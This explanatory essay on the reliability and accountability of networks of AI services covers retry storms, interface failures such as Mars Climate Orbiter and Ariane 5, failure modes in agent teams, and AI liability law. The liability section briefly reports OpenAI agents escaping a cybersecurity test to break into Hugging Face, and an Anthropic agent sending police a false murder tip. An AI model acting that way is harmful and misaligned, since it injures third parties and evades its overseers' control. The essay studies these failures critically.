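Here w<sub>L</sub> is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w<sub>C</sub> is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Below the safe load, the service always recovers once the trigger is gone. In the example, w<sub>L</sub> is 4 and w<sub>C</sub> is 1. If the overload also fills the server's memory and halves its speed, w<sub>C</sub> is 2 and the safe load falls to 125.

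| Retries allowed | Demand if every attempt fails | Safe load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 333 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 250 |
| No limit | No limit | None |

A service above its safe load is vulnerable, but a short trigger may do no lasting damage. In the example, the service recovers if retries have multiplied the load by less than 1,000/700, or about 1.43, when the trigger ends. Engineers therefore have a limited time to remove the trigger.

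Companies run services in the vulnerable range because avoiding it is expensive. To be safe at a load of 700 with three retries, a company would need a capacity of more than 2,800. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which is a fast store of recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests, the same database can support 3,000. But if the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 requests reach the database. The database then answers too late for the results to be stored, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues, even though both parts work.

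### How common are metastable failures?

Bronson and colleagues (2021) named these failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* and illustrated them with simplified examples from Facebook. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

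Huang and colleagues then searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 failures that looked metastable. They added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organizations. About 45 percent of the triggers were engineering errors, such as a faulty configuration or a hidden bug, and about 35 percent of incidents involved a sudden rise in load. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and the longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days. The shortest lasted about ten minutes and hit a database cluster running at only 10 to 30 percent of its capacity. The cluster recovered by itself when the trigger ended, as expected from the formula.

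The study can't show how often metastable failures happen, because companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents, and some reports were so vague that the researchers had to use their judgment. But at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade fit the pattern. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls such failures rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

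A feedback loop can also form without retries. Twitter's case began with a test at peak load. As the queue grew, the program had to search more memory for data it could discard. This slowed its work on the queue, which then grew longer.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace all such cases to a common cause. Each component responds to a shock in a way that would stabilize it if it were alone, but its response destabilizes another component, which responds in turn. A caller retries to make up for a lost answer, and a server catches up by working through its queue in order, but together they produce a storm of retries. Such failures can also occur without overload, as at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

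This weakens one of the safety advantages of CAIS, which is that developers can test each service at length before anyone relies on it. Such tests can find faults within a service, but not a loop that exists only when the service is connected to others.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS rents computing power to a large part of the internet. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, that lasted more than 14 hours and began with a database service called DynamoDB.

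Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that AWS can lose one copy without harm. Shortly before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its own old one. The second Enactor, which routinely deletes old plans, deleted the one now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region, and no Enactor could repair the records.

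Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., which fixed the original fault. But EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, also depended on DynamoDB. Its management software needs a lease on a physical server to start new virtual machines there, and leases had been expiring while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many leases to renew that the renewals timed out before they finished. The software put them back in the queue and made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting machines to empty the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

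By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so some new virtual machines started without a working connection. An automatic health checker took machines out of service when it couldn't reach them and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checker, which led to the automatic removal of still more capacity. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the trigger had ended.

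The Enactors had a defect, so not every part worked. But AWS reports no bug in the lease software or the health checker, and the problems they caused lasted much longer than the loss of DynamoDB's addresses.

Microsoft 365 had an even longer outage on November 12, 2026, when customers had trouble for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made servers unresponsive under load. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the defect involved lock contention, in which operations wait for something that only one can use at a time.

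### Remedies and their costs

A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of normal traffic. With a budget of 10 percent, 700 requests a second can become at most 770, which the service can handle as soon as its capacity returns. Three layers with the same budget multiply demand by at most 1.1³, or about 1.33, instead of 64. During a brief network fault, however, some users get an error that one more attempt would have avoided.

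With backoff, a caller waits longer before each new attempt, for instance one second, then two, then four. Programmers add a random delay so that callers that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once. Backoff gives the server time to clear its queue, but users wait longer. It also only postpones the retries, so if the overload outlasts the delays and new users keep arriving, demand in the example climbs back to 2,800. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that a server could avoid the storm without these delays by handling original requests before retries, if it can tell them apart.

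A circuit breaker is code that stops a caller from sending requests to a service after too many have failed. It then lets an occasional request through to check whether the service has recovered. This protects a failing service but can turn a partial failure into a complete one. If one of ten databases behind a service is down, a badly configured breaker may also block the nine tenths of requests that would have succeeded.

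Load shedding means rejecting some requests immediately so that the server can answer the rest in time. Some customers get nothing, so someone has to decide whose requests matter most. Engineers shed load in more than half of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied, but it was hard to know how much to shed. In the Twitter test, engineers shed load three times, but the service stayed below its target until they restarted it.

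Companies can also look for these failures in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the gaming platform's cluster manager and proved that the new version recovers from shocks. The proof covers only specified kinds of shock, but it holds even if the designers don't know which fault a shock would expose.

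Every remedy also adds something that can go wrong. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the subsystems that engineers add for reliability among the permanent causes of outages. At AWS, for example, the spare Enactors and the health checker were both meant to keep customers online.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a similar argument about industrial plants in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought two properties make serious accidents unavoidable in some systems. The first is complex interactions, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, in which each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few substitutes.

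A university is complex but loosely coupled, because an unexpected clash between two departments can usually wait. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, so when it stops, people can find where the problem is. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, although they may be rare.

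Perrow also thought that organizations could not manage complex, tightly coupled systems well. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires local discretion because only the people nearby can work out what is happening. He doubted that an organization could have both.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied that some organizations had avoided disaster for long periods. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organizations. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but during flight operations authority can move to whoever knows most about a problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crew trains constantly, and people check one another's work.

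These studies are good evidence that the combination is possible, but weaker evidence that the practices caused the safety, because the researchers chose organizations with good records. Other organizations may have followed the same practices and still had accidents. The practices are also expensive, so they may be harder to sustain for a firm that has to make a profit than for a navy.

The AWS outage fits parts of both accounts. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, and an unplanned interaction between two of them started the outage, as Perrow would have expected. But the recovery took longer because nobody had a procedure for the collapse of the lease system, and the Berkeley researchers would have recommended practicing for it. AWS has since said it is building tests of that recovery. Practice probably shortens outages more reliably than it prevents them, since engineers can rehearse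 a recovery without knowing what will trigger the next failure.

### Which of these conditions apply to AI services?

AI services have already had retry storms. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a May 29, 2026 outage of Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. A component that distributed requests ran short of memory, and errors spread across several models and regions. The service began to recover after engineers disabled the component, but it failed again because another Microsoft service was flooding it with retries. Microsoft had trusted this internal service and had not limited its requests strictly enough. The outage lasted almost seven and a half hours and ended after engineers moved the retries to a separate group of servers. It is unclear from Microsoft's account whether the retries would have kept the overload going indefinitely,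 so this may not have been a metastable failure.

AI services also share suppliers. On June 8, 2026, Azure OpenAI slowed down again. Templafy's *AI Services are impacted by an Azure Open AI services incident* (2026) reports delays and failures in software that drafts documents. Boost.ai's *Performance degradation of Azure OpenAI models* (2026) reports slow answers and timeouts in that company's AI features on the same day. A customer who used one of these products as a backup for the other would have had trouble with both. The model providers depend on suppliers too. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers that Microsoft's November outage affected.

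A backup adds little if it depends on the same provider as the main service, and a second checker adds little if it runs on the same model as the first. If a main service and its backup are each down 1 percent of the time, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year if their outages are unrelated, but for about 88 hours if every outage comes from the shared provider.

Using two model providers protects a single customer when one provider fails, but it may not work if every customer does it. If two providers of equal size each run at 70 percent of capacity and one fails, the other would face a load of 140 percent of its capacity when all the customers switch. It would be overloaded unless it kept enough spare capacity or turned new traffic away. This is an inference from how servers fail.

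The effect of correlated errors on load is also an inference, because Kim and colleagues measured how agent teams amplify mistakes but not how mistakes add to traffic. Suppose one task in ten gets an unusable answer and the orchestrator allows three more attempts. If each attempt fails independently, a task takes 1.11 attempts on average. If all copies of the model misread the same tenth of the tasks, the average is 1.3, and the extra attempts all fail. If an update to the model then made half the tasks fail every time, the average would rise to 2.5, and every customer using the updated model would send more traffic to the same provider at the same time.

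Unpredictable response times are probably a bigger difference from ordinary software. A database usually takes about the same time for similar requests, so a long silence suggests a fault. An AI agent may need two seconds for one question and several minutes for another, and the caller often can't predict which. Suppose 95 percent of requests take 2 seconds of computing and 5 percent take 60, for an average of 4.9 seconds per request. If callers give up after 30 seconds and retry three times, while the server keeps working on abandoned requests, the average rises to 13.9 seconds and the long requests never succeed. A service that would otherwise run at 40 percent of capacity is then overloaded, even though nothing has broken. Providers can reduce this risk by sending answers piece by piece, so callers can tell a slow answer from a lost one, and by stopping work when a caller disconnects.

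AI agents may also retry in ways that a simple limit would miss. An agent that gets no answer could rephrase its question, try another service or start more agents. A well-designed agent could instead read an overload warning and wait, which most ordinary programs don't do.

By Perrow's standards, a network of AI services would be complex if agents chose which other services to call, because no engineer would have a full list of the connections. Buyers have more control over how tightly the services are coupled. A company that needs a market report by Friday can let its agents wait an hour, but a bank that checks card payments for fraud can't. High-reliability organizations would be harder to copy. An aircraft carrier's crew trains together under one command, whereas the services in a network might belong to a dozen competing companies, none of which could order the others to join a drill.

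## What goes wrong where separately built parts meet?

Retry storms can happen even when every message between services is correct. Parts can also fail to work together because their builders made different assumptions about what the messages mean. Suppose a weather service sends the number 20 to a farm's watering program. The programmer on the receiving end has to know whether that is Celsius or Fahrenheit, whether it is a forecast or a measurement, and what the service sends when its thermometer breaks. Engineers can answer these questions in a specification, but only if someone thinks to ask them. They tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, which varies from team to team.

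The number of places where parts can meet grows faster than the number of parts. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts have 45 and 100 parts have 4,950. Information hiding keeps most of those pairs from exchanging anything, but parts can still affect one another in ways nobody planned.

Errors add up along a chain too. If a task passes through 20 handoffs that each succeed 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the task succeeds about 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). If a check after each handoff catches nine errors in ten and someone corrects them, the failure rate per handoff falls to 0.2 percent and the task succeeds about 96 percent of the time. A check helps much less if the checker shares the mistaken assumption that caused the error.

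### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on September 23, 1999, as it was going into orbit. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and monitored it from Denver, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated its path. The *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how the two sides came to use different units.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to unload them. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push in pound-seconds and wrote it to a file, but the navigators' software read the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometers above Mars.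 It came within about 57 kilometers, well below the 80 kilometers it needed to survive.

Apart from the units, both programs calculated correctly. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the ground program didn't follow it, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the two programs together from end to end. Such a test, using a thruster firing of known size, would have given an answer that was wrong by a factor of 4.45.

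There were later chances to catch the error. The orbiter's onboard software used the correct units and sent its own calculations to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. Format errors made the ground file unusable for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use it, the navigators could see that it underestimated the pushes, but they pursued the problem by email instead of through the formal anomaly-reporting system.

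An unplanned connection between the orbiter's solar panel and the navigation software made the error worse. The panel was not symmetrical, so sunlight turned the spacecraft and the wheels needed unloading 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the orbiter every day, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. Few people would have expected the panel and the software to need an interface.

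### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on the Ariane 4.

The software was part of a unit that measured the rocket's motion and sent the results to the main computer, which steered. One function aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off, so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in the last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

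Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. Programmers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and had protected four of them. They believed the other three would stay within a safe range and left them unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor.

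The unit then reported a fault and shut down its processor, as its specification required. Shutting down makes sense when a part breaks at random, because a backup can take over, but this backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer interpreted a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

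The supplier had built what the specification called for, but the project's partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's flight path out of the unit's requirements. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to use real units in its simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software substitutes. The board found the technical reasons for this valid but thought it risky to assume that earlier tests and use on Ariane 4 had proved the unit sound. A substitute contains only the behavior its programmers know about, so it can't expose an assumption they have overlooked.

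### HealthCare.gov

On October 1, 2013, the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people could buy health insurance. Only six people managed to apply and choose a plan on the first day. The federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had divided the work into 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services.

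For HealthCare.gov, QSSI built the system for creating accounts, and CGI Federal built the main marketplace. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) reports that QSSI did not know every visitor would have to pass through its system. QSSI expected many people to browse plans with a separate tool that needed no account. CMS postponed that tool shortly before the launch, and CMS officials later said it would have required an account anyway. QSSI therefore planned for too little traffic, and visitors got stuck at account creation. Programmers got stuck there too, which kept them from seeing how many faults the marketplace had.

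This is a less clear example than the two space accidents, because the marketplace had serious faults of its own. Some operations that needed one or two database requests made more than 100. But CMS also had nobody clearly responsible for making the parts work together. An adviser had recommended appointing a systems integrator, but CMS's technical leaders believed CMS already filled that role. The components arrived too late for a complete end-to-end test, and CMS launched on schedule anyway. A test that sent a large simulated crowd along the same route as real customers would probably have found the bottleneck at the entrance.

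After the launch, each contractor could monitor only its own system, and the repair team often learned from CNN that the site was down. The site worked for most users within two months. By then CMS had put people from different companies in one operations center, appointed QSSI as the integrator and brought in outside engineers, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

### How common are interface errors?

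Official investigations cover only spectacular failures, but in 1993 Robyn Lutz studied a broader sample of errors, which engineers had found while testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. Engineers usually find mistakes inside a module earlier, when they test it alone, so later testing finds a larger share of interface errors. The sample is still good evidence about which errors survive separate testing.

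David Garlan, Robert Allen and John Ockerbloom described a related problem in 1995, which they called architectural mismatch. When they tried to build a programming environment from existing software, they found that the parts were built on conflicting assumptions about the overall design. For example, the programmers of several parts had each assumed that their part would run the main loop, which waits for events and determines what happens next. This conflict is over control, so converting data between formats does not solve it. Two AI agents could have the same conflict if developers set up each one as an orchestrator, with both assigning work and waiting for the other to report back.

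### Fourteen failure modes in agent teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with expert annotators to study 150 records of AI agent teams at work, and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three categories. They then applied this taxonomy to 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems, using a language model to label failures at that scale.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples, with their share of all failures |
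|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These figures show each type's share of failures, not how often teams fail. The middle category also overstates communication problems. Its largest mode, at about 13 percent of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can happen to an agent working alone. Failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding information together make up only about 9.5 percent. But disobeying instructions can also be a handoff failure if the instructions came from another agent.

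The exact percentages are uncertain. In a subset of 210 records, the three categories had shares of 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 percent. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, also found that language models used as judges can attribute the same failure to different causes, even when they have the same answer and the same definitions.

Later work suggests that checking deserves more attention than its 23.5 percent share implies. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents approved a faulty result in 66 percent of failed runs but only 14 percent of successful ones. The figures were 83 and 43 percent for Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has often passed a bad check. But approving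 a faulty result still distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode did.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents made forecasts one after another, and the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In another case, agents criticized one another's forecasts and dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree. These are single cases, but the first resembles the loss of the Mars orbiter, where one team's software used another team's numbers without checking them.

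Most of these teams worked for one owner and shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy to agents that have separate clients and private information. A few of the taxonomy's failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Others change meaning, because the same act can be loyal to one client and a failure for another. Withholding information is a mistake among teammates, but it may be an agent's duty when it negotiates a price. Other failures arise only when agents have separate clients or private information, and the original taxonomy has no equivalent for them.

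### Natural language as an interface

AI services that use language models can exchange ordinary sentences, which makes some misunderstandings easier to repair. If the orbiter's file had contained "10 pound-seconds" instead of a bare number, a language model could have converted the units. The model could probably also have read the file during the four months when format errors made it unusable. When a message is unclear, the receiving agent can ask what it means, so engineers don't have to foresee every misunderstanding.

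In exchange, engineers lose most of their automatic checks. In many programming languages each value has a type, such as a whole number or a date, and the compiler won't build a program that puts one type where another belongs. Programmers can also define units as types, so that the compiler rejects a program that adds pound-seconds to newton-seconds. No compiler can check a paragraph of English this way. One agent may write "next Friday" and another may book the wrong week, with no error message from either. *MAESTRO* reports that faulty runs of agent teams often finish without any clear sign of an error.

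Types would not have prevented all of these failures. A type that only distinguishes numbers from dates would have accepted the orbiter's file, since values in pound-seconds and newton-seconds are both numbers. On Ariane 5, the software detected the number that didn't fit, but its designers had specified the wrong response.

The flexibility of language helps only if agents use it. Cemri and colleagues found agents that went ahead with an ambiguous task instead of asking a question, and misalignment even among agents that communicated in natural language within the same system. A common message standard therefore can't solve the problem by itself, because an agent also has to work out what information the others lack.

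Developers can combine the two approaches by putting amounts, units, dates and permissions in typed fields, which ordinary code can check, and leaving explanations in plain text. This works well for an invoice or a thruster firing, but helps much less with something like a general impression of another person's argument, which has no obvious fields.

### Are readable interfaces competitive?

Ngo used passing on such an impression as an example of a task that doesn't separate cleanly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he adds that he doesn't object to modules themselves, only to requiring that people specify or understand the modules and the interfaces between them.

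Kim and colleagues' experiments with agent teams support the part about tasks for some kinds of work, such as planning in Minecraft, but not for others, such as financial analysis. Ngo's example is also difficult partly because it assumes that one service has to pass its impression to another. An essay-writing service could read the same conversations and papers itself, although it might interpret them differently.

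His claim that learned interfaces would outperform readable ones is harder to test, but the orbiter shows how it could be right. Suppose engineers had trained the ground program and the navigation software as one network, using records of many flights, to reduce errors in the predicted path. Training would probably have corrected for the factor of 4.45 without anyone noticing the mismatch. In that case, a learned interface would be more reliable than a written one that a team failed to follow.

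The same method would not have helped much with Ariane 5. A network trained only on Ariane 4 flights would also have encountered speeds outside its training data, and its behavior at those speeds would have been hard to predict. The investigators read the code and the memory of the recovered units and identified the exact conversion that failed. With a trained network, they might have learned only that its output was wrong.

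Learned interfaces are also difficult to share between companies. Two developers would have to train their systems together, and retraining either system could make its messages unreadable to the other. Text works between models from rival companies and remains usable after an update, even if the style changes. So laboratories will probably use learned connections inside their own systems and readable messages between companies. This is only an inference from these difficulties, but if it is right, outside inspectors could read the messages between companies but couldn't see much of the important coordination, which would happen inside each company's systems.

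Drexler argues that such a black box only hides the complexity of the work, since it would still need the equivalent of a full range of services and some way to coordinate them. He also thinks asking how to divide a universal system is misleading, because developers build broad systems by combining parts that already work, such as the vision and planning components of a self-driving car.

The argument about hidden complexity is partly convincing, because something has to coordinate the work in either design. But two systems can do the same job with very different internal structures. Mixtral's experts hardly specialized by subject, so a unified agent doesn't have to contain anything resembling a translation service or a planning service. The argument also doesn't show that coordination is equally efficient inside a network and between services. If it is much more efficient inside a network,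 Ngo can accept everything Drexler says about equivalence and still expect the unified agent to outcompete separate services.

AI agents that use search engines and databases can be described well as combinations of parts that already work. That description fits less well for models that learn to interpret images and plan in the same training process. It also makes reusing a part sound safer than it is, because the part worked under certain conditions, and on Ariane 5 those conditions had changed.

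When the boundaries between services are visible, engineers can test them by deliberately sending a number in the wrong units, or a forecast with no supporting evidence, and checking whether the receiving service detects the problem. This is much harder in a system with no identifiable handoffs. Engineers can still feed it bad information, but they may not be able to find out which internal step should have caught it.

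## How are firms held to account, and what would hold AI services to account?

Finding the step that failed also matters after an accident, because it helps determine who should pay for the damage. Companies take precautions partly because, if they cause harm, they could owe damages, lose customers or lose their license to operate. These threats work only on someone with money, a reputation or future income to lose. An AI service may have none of these, although the company that sells it usually does.

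### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a service has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 100, and precautions costing 5 would cut the chance to 2 percent. The expected harm would fall from 10 to 2, a saving of 8, so the precautions are worth their cost. A provider that has to pay for all the harm will take them. But a provider with assets of 10 can't pay more than 10. Precautions would cut its expected payment from 1 to 0.2, a saving of only 0.8, so it won't spend the 5. Lawyers call a defendant who is too poor to pay "judgment-proof", and Steven Shavell analyzed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

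| Provider's assets | Expected payment without precautions | Expected payment with precautions | Saving | Spends 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 4 | No |
| 75 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 | Yes |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 | Yes |

Under strict liability, the provider pays however careful it was, so it needs assets of more than 62.5 for the precautions to save it more than they cost. Under a negligence rule, only careless providers pay, so precautions save the provider 10 percent of its assets, and assets above 50 are enough. A negligence rule therefore gives somewhat poorer providers a financial reason to take precautions, but a court has to decide what care would have been reasonable, and there is little agreement on that for AI agents.

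Strict liability avoids this difficulty, which may be one reason it gained support in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner pays for any harm the tiger does. He also warns that it could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for the harm customers cause with its model may well prefer to do the customers' work itself.

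Human firms exploit the judgment-proof problem too. In the 1960s William Carlton divided his New York taxis among ten companies with two cabs each and carried only the minimum insurance on each cab. After one of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court ruled in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) that this arrangement alone did not make Carlton personally liable. An AI company could divide its business the same way more cheaply, because it can run copies of one model for any number of subsidiaries.

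This is awkward for CAIS, because many small, specialized providers would have few assets to lose. Large providers aren't always better, though, because a developer worth $1 trillion has the same weak incentive to prevent a harm of $10 trillion as the provider with assets of 10 has to prevent a harm of 100. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that developers pay something for the risk of harms they could never cover afterwards.

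### Why reputation needs a price above cost

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that a company will keep a promise no court enforces if its future sales are profitable enough.

Suppose careful work costs a provider 100 a year and careless work costs 60, and customers can't tell the difference until later. At a price of 110, a careful provider earns 10 a year. One careless year earns an extra 40, but then the customers leave for good. With an interest rate of 10 percent, the lost future profits are worth 100 today, so careful work is more profitable. If competition pushes the price down to 103, the lost profits are worth only 30, which is less than the provider gains by being careless. The price has to be at least 104 for customers to get careful work.

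Cheap competing AI services could easily end up below that level. In Klein and Leffler's account, companies can compete on things other than price without destroying the premium, for instance by spending on a brand that becomes worthless if customers leave. A large AI developer has such a brand. When Windsurf lost most of its access to Claude, some of its customers wanted Claude specifically. But a small service that an orchestrator picks from a list may not have a brand that customers recognize.

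Reputation also fails if a provider can start again under a new name. In the example with a price of 110, a provider that can win back its business after two years loses profits worth only about 17, so it still profits from the careless year. Human companies change their names too. After a ValuJet plane crashed in 1996 and killed 110 people, the airline merged with a smaller one and took that airline's name, AirTran.

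An AI provider can also keep a service's name while replacing the model behind it. Customers who trusted last month's version then know something about the company's standards but little about the new model. Unlike a surgeon's patients, they can test the new model on a thousand old cases before relying on it.

### The company behind the service

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

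Holding the company liable makes sense because it decides how to test and monitor the service. As long as a solvent company controls the model, deterrence doesn't depend on whether the model would mind being punished. This no longer holds if nobody controls the model, as when someone anonymously modifies a model with public weights and releases it again.

The victim must also be able to identify the company. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize its own agents were responsible. In another case, according to Kahn, an Anthropic research agent tried to fill out visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments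 involved months later, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents in its logs. Both companies have assets and well-known names, but these do little to hold a company to account if nobody connects it with the harm.

Long supply chains make it harder to hold AI services to account. A clinic's AI assistant might use a model that one company built, a second modified and a third runs on its servers. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, each company can blame another. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, point out that a firm can move work to an outside service and still be responsible for it. An accounting firm can have an agent send documents to a dozen services, but the firm still has to sign the audit and defend it later.

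In Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, whether a company buys work as a component or keeps it in-house depends on how expensive the output is to verify and how far the company can transfer responsibility by contract or under professional rules. Extracting figures from invoices is easy to check, so the accounting firm can buy it as a component, but it would keep the evidence, the review and the signature in-house. They illustrate the theory with cases from law, medicine and procurement but don't test it on data. If they are right, companies will stay integrated around decisions they have to defend, even when technology makes the work easy to divide.

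### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on defective products and counts software as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date.

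Under the directive, a company that sells a product under its own name is liable as the manufacturer, even if another company built the model inside. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either company, leaving the two to divide the cost. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market becomes liable as the manufacturer of the new version. A company also can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product went on the market, if the defect came from a software update under the company's control.

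Victims also get help proving their claims. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

It is less clear how the directive applies to an agent that chooses other services while it works. A component counts only if the manufacturer controlled its integration, which includes consenting to it. A court would have to decide whether a company that lets its agent call any service on the internet has consented to all of them.

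The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear its AI agent's losses. A company can avoid liability by proving that the defect was undiscoverable with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law rules this out. Developers of models that nobody fully understands might use this defense often. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but doesn't require them to.

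A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue over careless use or development of AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the center-right thought the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development, which could make a difference in cases like the Hugging Face attack. The models were in an internal test and the victim was a company, and either fact would probably have kept the product directive from applying.

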